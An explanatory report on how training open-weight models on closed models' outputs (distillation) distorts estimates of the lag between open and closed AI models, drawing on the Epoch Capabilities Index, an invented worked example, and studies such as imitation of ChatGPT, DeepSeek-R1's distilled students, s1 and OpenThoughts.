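# How training on closed models' outputs distorts measurements of the gap between open and closed AI models

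## How is the gap between open and closed models measured, and what is distillation?

An open-weight AI model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Parameters are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface (API). OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, including Kimi (Moonshot AI), Qwen (Alibaba), GLM (Z.ai) and DeepSeek (from the company of the same name).

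On benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, the best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. This lag may understate how far behind open developers are in knowing how to build such systems. Some open-weight models were trained partly on text generated by closed models, a practice now known as distillation, and a developer can copy an ability this way without knowing how to produce it from scratch. The size of this effect is disputed.

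"Open-weight" is a weaker standard than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none supplied the information about training data that the definition requires. Outsiders can therefore inspect these models' parameters but not the full list of their training data, where any outputs taken from a closed model would appear.

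### Months and points

The gap between open and closed models can be measured on a chart of test scores against release dates. One line traces the best closed model to date, and a lower line traces the best open-weight model. The vertical distance between the lines is the difference in score. The horizontal distance is the lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

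How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the best models are improving. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the top score on its capability index rose by 6 points a year before the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long step-by-step working before they answer, and by 14 points a year after September 2024. A 7-point gap was equivalent to fourteen months at the old pace and is equivalent to six at the new one. Open developers could therefore stay the same number of points behind and still appear to be catching up when the gap is measured in months.

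A lag can also be measured backward or forward in time. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the closed frontier was where the best open-weight model is today. The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight models will take to reach today's closed frontier. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* illustrates the difference with OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, which crossed several of the same score thresholds on 20 January 2025. The lag is 4.3 months either way, but nobody could know the forward-looking lag from September until R1 crossed those thresholds in January.

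The backward-looking and forward-looking estimates agree only if both trend lines rise at the same steady rate. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. The backward-looking estimate put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. If the overall trend for Chinese models held, they would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about eleven months after its launch, or in under nine months if Moonshot or Z.ai kept to its own steeper trend. These forward-looking figures are less reliable because they depend on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and on the trend lines staying straight. For this reason, published gap estimates are nearly always backward-looking.

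### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is poorly suited to comparing models over several years. Early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, and at both extremes the scores barely distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Models are also not all tested on the same benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses these problems by putting models and benchmarks on one scale, using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The idea comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare pupils who had taken different exams.

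As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The score it expects is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The steeper the benchmark's slope, the faster the score changes on either side of that point. For example, WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

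A statistical fit estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the observed scores, with a range of plausible values for each. To be included, a model needs at least four scores that are neither very low nor very high. Epoch then sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Only differences on this scale are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" that the evaluator METR measures, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that still held, a gap of 8 points would mean tasks about three times as long.

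The fit uses only benchmark scores, not information about who trained a model, when, with how much computation, or on what data. Two models with identical scores therefore get the same index value, even if one developer devised all its own methods and the other trained on a rival model's answers.

### From points to months

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI identified the open-weight model with the highest index value so far on each day from 1 January to 28 May. It then found the latest date on which the overall record-holder was not significantly better than that model, and counted the days from that date to the day being measured.

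The measured lag depends on how "not significantly better" is defined. Index values are uncertain, so Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. Under this generous rule, a model that is probably somewhat worse still counts as level, and the average lag is four months. If the open-weight model's central estimate must exceed the older model's, the average lag is six months. The difference in score doesn't depend on such a rule, and it averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points equals nearly seven months, which is closer to the stricter six-month estimate than to the headline figure of four.

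Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate covered a longer period, from January 2023 onward. Its headline lag was three months, based on a calculated lag of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3). The calculation also gave a difference of 7 points (interval 0 to 14). The lag varied widely around the average. By Epoch's count, DeepSeek-V2 took about fourteen months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini.

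The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened. The later figure is well within the earlier interval, and Epoch changed both the period and the averaging method. It averaged across score levels in October and across days in May. Epoch also expected the October figures to overstate the gap at that moment, because several new open-weight models did not yet have enough test results. In May, it said its estimate might understate the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

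A third figure often cited in these discussions is Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. This figure compares models by country, which overlaps with the open-closed comparison because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed. But it counts closed Chinese models among the followers, and not Meta's Llama. It also treats two models as equal only if they are within one index point of each other, which is much stricter than the 5% rule. And because it averages over days from 2023 on, the long wait for a Chinese model to pass GPT-4, which ended in May 2024, makes up a large part of the record. In the LessWrong post, restricting the analysis to Chinese open-weight models barely changed the results from July 2024 onward but made the gap notably larger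 before then.

Later figures mostly stay within the same range. On the index values that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 scored 157.3, about 5 points below the leader, Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first closed model to pass Kimi K3's level, on 5 March. By the strict rule, Kimi K3 was therefore 4.4 months behind at release and 5.9 months behind by 1 September, although neither its score nor GPT-5.4 Pro's had changed. This kind of lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release reduces it, so the date of an estimate can change the result by more than a month.

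Mozilla fitted METR's time-horizon data instead and also got 4.4 months. Narrower tests in the autumn of 2026 gave longer lags. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, where GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. In the newest count, dated 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put two current open-weight models behind the closed frontier, Kimi K3.1 Pro by 93 days and Amazon's Ergo by 177 days.

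### Two meanings of distillation

Distillation now commonly means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It used to mean, more narrowly, training the student to match the teacher's probabilities, a sense that Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. "Probability matching" is a clearer name for this narrower sense.

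The difference lies in how much the student sees. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 90% to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney" and small amounts to thousands of other tokens. In probability matching, the student sees that whole list and training reduces

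$$-\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$. In training on outputs, the student sees only the token $y$ that the teacher happened to produce, and training reduces $-\log p_S(y)$. If the teacher's tokens are drawn at random from its own probabilities, the second quantity averages out to the first over many samples. Training on outputs is thus a noisier way to the same end, and the student needs many answers to learn what a single look at the list would have told it.

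Developers can do probability matching with their own models, and anyone can do it with an open-weight teacher. But according to Interconnects, a closed model's API does not expose the necessary information. Customers get only text, and often not all of it, because closed developers commonly hide the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Google at first showed Gemini's traces but soon hid them, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. From here on, "distillation" means training on outputs unless the narrower sense is specified.

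### Where a teacher's outputs can enter training

Developers build a modern language model in stages, and a teacher can contribute to each of them, though in different ways.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. Closed models' text can enter this data accidentally, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot writing, or deliberately, when a developer pays for a stronger model to clean, rewrite or sort documents. Interconnects describes most distillation as fairly benign work of this sort, which uses many tokens of a model's output to produce a few good ones for training.

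Mid-training continues the next-token prediction of pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data, typically with more mathematics, code and long documents. At this stage, a teacher model can supply whole problems with worked solutions. Developers draw the line between pretraining and mid-training in different places.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on example requests paired with answers it should reproduce. This is the most direct way to train on a closed model's outputs, because the developer can send it the requests and use its replies as the answers. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, held 20 billion tokens, and according to Interconnects, a developer could build such a set from a teacher's outputs. But more data is not always better, and researchers have repeatedly seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student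 worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A teacher can write the tasks and grade the attempts, and Anthropic has alleged that DeepSeek used Claude for grading, among other things. But the student has to make the attempts itself, and generating them takes most of the computing in this stage. For that reason, Interconnects argues that distillation from a stronger teacher has become harder as the best models have come to depend on reinforcement learning at scale. A developer that has collected millions of a closed model's answers must still supply the chips and engineering for this last stage.

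## Why would distillation distort a measurement of the gap?

The lag calculated from benchmark scores is real even if the open developer trained its model on a closed model's answers. But it is misleading when people use it to measure something else, usually how good open developers are at building AI systems.

### Three quantities behind one number

The *measured lag* is the lag in benchmark scores described so far. It is the right figure for judging how capable the models users can download today are, and how long ago that level of ability was new, regardless of how developers made the models.

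The *no-teacher lag* is the lag that would exist if open developers had never trained on closed models' outputs, either directly or indirectly (for example, through another open model or chatbot text on the web). Nobody can observe it, because open developers did have access to those outputs.

The *method gap* is how far open developers are behind closed developers in knowing how to produce a capability themselves. Measured in months, it is how long ago closed developers knew what open developers know now. It affects whether open developers could take the lead, or keep advancing on their own if closed developers managed to stop them from training on closed models' outputs.

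The no-teacher lag differs from the method gap because it also depends on computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), spent together. If Z.ai's engineers learned all of Anthropic's methods, the method gap between the two companies would be zero, but Z.ai would still have less than a tenth of Anthropic's computing budget. It would probably still release weaker models, so a no-teacher lag would remain.

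### How a closed model raises its rival's score

Epoch's essay lists three ways for a developer with little computing power to catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Inventing or copying methods adds to what the developer knows, but training on outputs may not. Suppose a closed developer works out how to train a model that repairs software over many steps. Anyone with an account can get repairs from the finished model, and a second developer can train on those repairs until its own model does something similar. The second developer's model then has the ability, but the developer still lacks the practice tasks, grading methods and lessons from failed experiments that produced it.

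The closed model's capability therefore affects the comparison in two ways. It sets the level that the open-weight model has to reach, and through its outputs it also raises the open-weight model towards that level. When the best closed models improve, the next version of a student trained on their outputs can improve too, even if its developer has discovered nothing new. Developers can switch to a better teacher quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a campaign that the company attributes to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

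Distillation is a confound for the method gap, meaning a separate influence that moves the measurement in the same way as the gap itself. The same scores, and so the same four-month lag, might come from developers whose methods are four months old or from developers whose methods are a year old but who trained on a good closed model's outputs.

Anthropic applies this argument to American export controls on chips. It says observers are wrong to take rapid Chinese progress as evidence that innovation can get around the controls, because that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells access to models that others distill and supports the controls. The logic still holds, but we have only Anthropic's word for how much of the progress depends on extraction.

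A narrowing gap does not prove distillation either. SCSP, a think tank that takes the threat seriously, concedes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that benchmark data alone cannot separate home-grown progress from gains due to distillation. The timing also gives little support for attributing the narrowing to distillation. SCSP's rough readings of the Epoch Capabilities Index put the gap between American and Chinese models at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), three American security agencies date the alleged extraction to "at least late 2024". Most of the narrowing came before that date, and the gap widened afterwards. Earlier, undetected distillation could still have contributed to the narrowing.

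### An invented example

In this invented example, a closed developer releases a new model on the first of every month. Its 1 January 2025 model scores 100, and each later model scores one point more than the last. Two open developers, Ash and Birch, have equally good methods and as much computing power as the closed developer. On its own, each could release a model on 1 January 2026 that scores 100, twelve months after the closed developer reached that score.

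Ash does exactly that. Birch also trains on answers from the closed model of 1 October 2025, which scores 109. This raises Birch's score two-thirds of the way from 100 to 109, to 106. The closed developer reached 106 on 1 July 2025, which puts Birch six months behind.

Birch knows no more than Ash about how to build a model. But published lags use only the best open-weight model, so the reported lag is Birch's six months, and Ash's model doesn't affect it. A single developer that trains on a closed model's outputs can therefore set the reported lag for all open developers.

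Now suppose open research slows down. By 1 January 2027 the closed frontier has reached 124, but the open developers' own methods can only reach 106, so Ash is eighteen months behind. Birch trains on the closed model of 1 October 2026, which scores 121, and again gets two-thirds of the way from 106 to that score. Its model scores 116, which the closed developer reached on 1 May 2026, so Birch is eight months behind.

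| Release date (invented) | Closed frontier | Ash, no teacher | Ash's lag | Birch, with teacher | Birch's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 112 | 100 | 12 months | 106 | 6 months |
| 1 January 2027 | 124 | 106 | 18 months | 116 | 8 months |

The open developers have lost six months of ground in their methods, and the headline lag has grown by two.

The same arithmetic works for other numbers as long as the closed frontier climbs steadily. Let $L_0$ be the no-teacher lag, $d$ the age of the teacher on the day the student comes out, and $\beta$ the share of the distance between the developer's own level and the teacher's level that distillation covers. If the frontier rises by $g$ points a month, the developer's own work would leave it $gL_0$ points below the frontier, and the teacher is $gd$ points below. The student ends up a share $\beta$ of the way from one to the other,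 so

$$\text{measured lag} = (1-\beta)\,L_0 + \beta\,d$$

For Birch, $\beta$ is two-thirds and $d$ is three months. If $\beta$ were zero, the measured lag would equal the no-teacher lag. If $\beta$ were one, the student would match its teacher, and the measured lag would be the teacher's age, whether the open developers' methods were one year old or five. The size of $\beta$ for real models has to be measured, and it very likely differs from task to task.

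### Why the measured lag is not in error

Six months is still the correct lag if the question is what people can download on 1 January 2026. The cybersecurity lag that Barry measured is a real example. A hospital defending its network against attackers who use GLM-5.3 needs to know what the model can do, whether Z.ai devised the training itself or had help from a closed model. Adjusting the lag for distillation would do harm because it would suggest that the hospital has more time than it does.

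The measured lag is also the relevant measure for a closed developer worried about losing business to cheaper open models, since its customers can switch to a distilled model as easily as to any other. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks and multi-step computer tasks that Anthropic built its revenue on. They also report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

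Distillation might, however, raise test scores by more than it raises general ability, in which case the measured lag would mislead users as well. A White House memorandum of April 2026 takes roughly this view. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises it as saying that distilled models perform comparably on select benchmarks without fully replicating the originals. This is a weakness of the benchmarks, and a developer can also exploit it without a teacher by training for the test. Broader and better-guarded benchmarks would reduce this weakness but not the confound, because even a perfect test of a student's abilities would not show how its developer achieved them.

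### What would have happened without a teacher

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, says that measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

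Even this experiment would not exactly measure the no-teacher lag, because it removes the distilled data and keeps everything else the same, whereas a real developer without a teacher would have used its money and staff for something else. It might, for example, have bought reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic grading. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, considers these a neglected factor in the gap. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) writes that the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and that the developers following them buy the same material later at a steep discount.

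Informed people disagree about how much a developer could have made up in such ways. *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (Xu, 2026), written after visits to most of the leading Chinese developers, describes distillation as a shortcut for independent companies that are short of good data, and says losing it would be "a temporary setback". Xu and CNAS agree that China has no developed industry selling expert-written training data. CNAS takes this as a sign that Chinese developers depend on distillation. Xu replies, in effect, that such an industry is easy to start and would appear once there was demand for it. They could both be right if the dependence is real today but would not last. Xu also claims that AI teams inside big technology companies have much less need of the shortcut. That is harder to reconcile with SCSP's report that Anthropic attributed the largest distillation campaign,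 with 28.8 million exchanges, to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

Losing access to closed models now is also different from never having had it. If closed companies cut off a developer tomorrow, the developer would keep the models it has already trained, and as CNAS points out, other developers can distil from those models in turn. If open developers kept pace for a year after a cut-off, that would be good evidence that they could manage without new outputs from closed models, but much weaker evidence about how they would have done without the earlier outputs.

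Officials and experts disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. The agencies that Caixin Global quotes call it "the core — not merely a supplement" of six Chinese companies' strategy, which would imply that without teacher models these companies would lag much further behind than measured. Kyle Chan, in written testimony for a congressional hearing in April 2026, called the distillation campaigns serious but argued that they do not fully explain Chinese developers' progress, because distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular developer. A measured lag of four months is compatible with all of these positions.

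### Know-how that comes with distillation, and know-how that spreads without it

Using a teacher well takes skill, so a developer's methods and its teacher are not as separate as the argument so far has assumed. Good questions to put to the teacher are often the hardest part to obtain, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, and choosing the teacher is not simple either. The projects that publish their full training recipes have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and often a smaller, unexpected model works best. After a first round of training on a teacher's answers, a developer still has to generate and filter more data before starting reinforcement learning.

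A strong distilled model is therefore evidence of some competence. In the invented example, if Ash had the same access as Birch but got nothing useful out of it, it would be fair to call Birch the better developer. But a strong distilled model doesn't show whether its developer knows how to reach a level of ability that no available model has reached. Lambert thinks a teacher helps most when a developer moves into an area where the closed models are far ahead, such as the physics research tested by the CritPt benchmark. The developer's own methods for that area may be weakest just when training on closed models' answers raises its score most.

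Methods also spread without distillation, through publications, gossip and researchers changing jobs. This narrows the method gap itself, so the resulting shorter lag is real. Epoch AI's essay gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, sometimes using several times less computation.

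Cloutier and colleagues argue that, throughout its history, the gap has opened each time a closed developer made an advance and closed as other developers identified and reverse-engineered it. They treat distillation as a secondary cause. They find that open developers have taken about half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. In the reasoning era, it took 8.5 months for an open model to close the gap that o1-preview had opened, and in the current era of AI agents, it took 4.8 months for one to pass Claude Opus 4.5. Their scores fit this account, but they would also fit one in which distillation became more effective from one era to the next, so the halving does not show which account is right.

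Epoch AI has a better reason for doubting that copied methods explain everything, which is that closed developers can copy methods too. They read what open developers publish, and they can pay more to hire researchers away. DeepSeek's published techniques, including a reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO, are as available to OpenAI as to Alibaba. If both sides gain equally, the gap doesn't change. Distillation from closed models gives more help to the developer that is behind, because it has more to learn from the other's outputs. Epoch's essay also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing for experiments than for their final training runs. They would have little reason to do that if they could get everything they needed by copying.

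### Models that closed developers have not released

A separate bias arises because the lag is measured from a closed model's release, when the developer may already have had the model for months. Cloutier and colleagues put this delay at 218 days for GPT-4. If Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as they assume, the delay before the release of Fable 5 was 114 days. Raschka adds the same caution to his figures.

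The release date is the right starting point for a user comparing the products on offer, but it is too late for measuring the method gap, because the closed developer had the necessary knowledge by the end of training, if not before. The measured lag therefore understates the method gap by the length of the delay before release, minus any similar delay on the open side. This would happen even if no open developer had trained on a closed model's outputs, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference between the measured lag and the method gap to distillation.

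The two biases interact, because rivals cannot distill a model that nobody outside the company can use. Epoch AI's essay lists this as one of the limits on distillation. A closed developer that holds back its best model therefore hides part of its lead and also leaves its rivals with only older models to distill.

### When distillation leaves the lag unchanged

Training on a closed model's outputs doesn't always change the measured lag. It has no effect if the teacher is no better than what the developer could have built anyway. In the formula, $d$ then equals $L_0$, and $\beta$ makes no difference. The lag also stays the same if the developer would have found equally good data elsewhere, or if another open-weight model, trained without a teacher, already holds the record. If a third developer in the invented example had released a model scoring 107 by its own methods on 1 January 2026, the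 headline lag would have been five months with or without Birch.

Distillation can also shorten the measured lag without changing its trend. If open developers had always had equally useful teachers and their own methods had stayed the same distance behind, every measurement would understate the lag in methods by the same amount, and a chart of the lag over time would correctly show no change. The trend is misleading only when access to teachers, their usefulness or the method gap itself changes, as the method gap did in Birch's second year.

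Timing also matters, because developers have had no time to train on the outputs of a model that has just come out. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 appeared in early June 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably did not influence Kimi K3 as a teacher, though earlier Claude models could have. Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters came out on 4 November, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, whose score it matched on the index that Raschka used. That is less than the three months that Epoch AI's essay takes as a plausible length for a new training run. If Moonshot used a closed teacher at all, it was probably an older and weaker model than Fable 5.1. Imitation alone would not have made K3.1 Pro better than that teacher, so the rest of the improvement had to come from elsewhere, such as Moonshot's own reinforcement learning or practice on tasks resembling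 the tests.

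## Does a student acquire its teacher's abilities or only its style?

Distillation can shorten the measured lag only if it raises a student's scores on tests of ability, rather than just making its answers sound better. The formula for the measured lag represents this effect as $\beta$, the share of the distance between student and teacher that training on the teacher's outputs covers. In the best-known experiment of 2023, that share was near zero for most tasks. Experiments with reasoning traces since 2025 have produced much larger values, but not for every student or kind of task.

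### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, several groups fine-tuned small open-weight models on its answers. The makers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that closed developers would soon have no advantage. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion by training their own imitation models, which are students that learn mainly to reproduce a closed chatbot's answers.

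The team started with GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. All three were base models, meaning they had no training beyond pretraining. The team trained them on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. For broad imitation, it collected existing ChatGPT conversations, including about 50,000 that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. For task-specific imitation, it had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions about subjects in Wikipedia.

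About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged around 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But benchmark scores on factual questions, exam questions and programming problems stayed flat or fell as the team added more broad imitation data. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after training on the broad mix, while ChatGPT scored 31. LLaMA scored 27 when trained on the 6,000 targeted examples instead.

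Training on the targeted data therefore closed 7 of the 11 points that separated the larger LLaMA from ChatGPT, a $\beta$ of nearly two-thirds. For the smaller LLaMA, it closed 5 of 14 points, a $\beta$ of about one-third. For broad imitation, $\beta$ was negative for both models.

Larger base models scored steadily higher, and Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would do better to improve their base models than to collect more of ChatGPT's answers. They argued that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, which uses roughly a thousand times more data than they had for imitation. Fine-tuning on a small set of answers mostly changes how the model uses what it already knows. It can even do harm, because a model trained to state facts it doesn't know may learn to guess.

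The paper's conclusion was narrower than its title, which is often quoted as a general verdict. The paper concluded that imitation could not close the gap "with current methods" unless developers had either far more data or stronger base models, and that two groups with equally good base models could easily copy each other's chatbots. It tested only fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, and noted that developers might gain more by using the teacher's feedback in reinforcement learning.

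### What fooled the raters

Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely their models copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, almost the same as the 83% for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. Copying ChatGPT's authoritative tone took less data. GPT-4, acting as judge, found that tone in 57% of LLaMA's answers before imitation training and 99% after 20 million tokens. The students also learned to decline offensive requests, as ChatGPT does.

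One of their examples is a question about how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the imitation model's was wrong throughout. A crowd worker would notice the errors only by knowing the subject or spending a long time checking. The team had already left programming prompts out of the comparison because crowd workers could not reliably judge the answers. Using GPT-4 in place of the workers didn't solve the problem, since its ratings followed the same trends.

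A ranking based on which of two answers users prefer could therefore make an imitation model look much closer to its teacher than it is. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses benchmark scores, which did not improve when models copied ChatGPT's style. But a developer could raise its model's score on a particular benchmark by training it on a teacher's answers to thousands of similar questions, as the Natural Questions result shows.

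### What reasoning traces changed

ChatGPT's answers gave students its results but little information about how it reached them. When a developer leaves a reasoning model's trace visible, a student can train on every step, including checks and abandoned attempts. DeepSeek gave the first large demonstration of this in January 2025, using its own model as the teacher.

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on 800,000 training examples generated with R1, according to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Four of these students came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to them afterwards. The table gives the Qwen students' scores, in per cent, on three benchmarks: AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students), MATH-500 (500 mostly easier competition problems) and GPQA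 Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
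| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

These gains are too large to be a matter of style, because each problem has a checkable answer. They are also uneven. The smallest student got three times GPT-4o's score on AIME but scored 16 points lower than it on GPQA, where random guessing would yield 25. Competition mathematics depends mostly on working carefully through a problem, but science questions also require facts, which a model with 1.5 billion parameters has little room to store.

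The second-to-last row of the table allows a rough estimate of $\beta$. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without R1's traces. If the result represents what a developer could achieve without distillation, distillation closed 78% of the remaining gap to R1 on AIME, 43% on GPQA, and 66% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. These figures come from a student much smaller than its teacher, and a better reinforcement-learning run would change them. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the cheaper route for small models, and that going beyond the existing frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

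For very small models, reinforcement learning alone may not work. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the answers only grew longer and more repetitive. A later run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics succeeded but reached only 22.3% on AIME 2024, less than half the score of the distilled student of the same size.

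### A thousand traces, and a million

Later work showed that a student may need relatively few traces. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a closed teacher, an experimental version of Google's Gemini that still showed its reasoning. They collected traces for 59,000 questions and kept 1,000, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

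The starting model solved 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the student solved 15, and the Gemini teacher solved 18. On GPQA, the starting model scored 49.0% and the student 56.6%. The team then tested the student again, appending the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning, which often led it to check its work. This raised its AIME total to 17 and its GPQA score to 59.6%.

With only 30 problems, a difference of one or two means little, but a difference of seven is harder to dismiss. The choice of questions mattered too. Training on a thousand random traces gave 11 correct answers, while training on all 59,000 gave 16, about the same as the selected thousand. The accuracy of the traces seemed unimportant, since only 53.6% of the selected ones reached the right answer.

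A thousand examples can hardly teach a model mathematics from scratch. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their student had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and that fine-tuning "just activates" an ability it had. They also presented the rise in scores with longer reasoning as a mark of success. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) weakens that claim. It reports the same pattern in models whether or not they had trained on a teacher's traces, mostly because cutting their reasoning short lowered their scores. The evidence that the student gained something from Gemini is its jump from 8 problems solved to 15.

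Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to choose questions, answers and teachers, then built a set of 1.2 million traces: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. The teacher was QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They set four tests aside until the end to check that they had not just tuned their recipe to the benchmarks. The student scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, against 8.0% for the starting model. Its score rose from 2.0% to 42.7% on a Harvard–MIT competition from February 2025, and from 16.3% to 51.7% on newer LiveCodeBench problems.

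These questions are new, so the student could not have memorised the answers. But they are of a familiar type, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar kinds of task. The fourth test came closer to an unfamiliar task. It used the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. The student scored 10.2% and the starting model 12.7%.

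The project's results also indicate how much the distiller's skill matters. Its previous dataset had a million examples, nearly as many as the final one, but the student trained on it scored 38.7% on AIME 2025, almost 15 points lower than the student trained on the final dataset.

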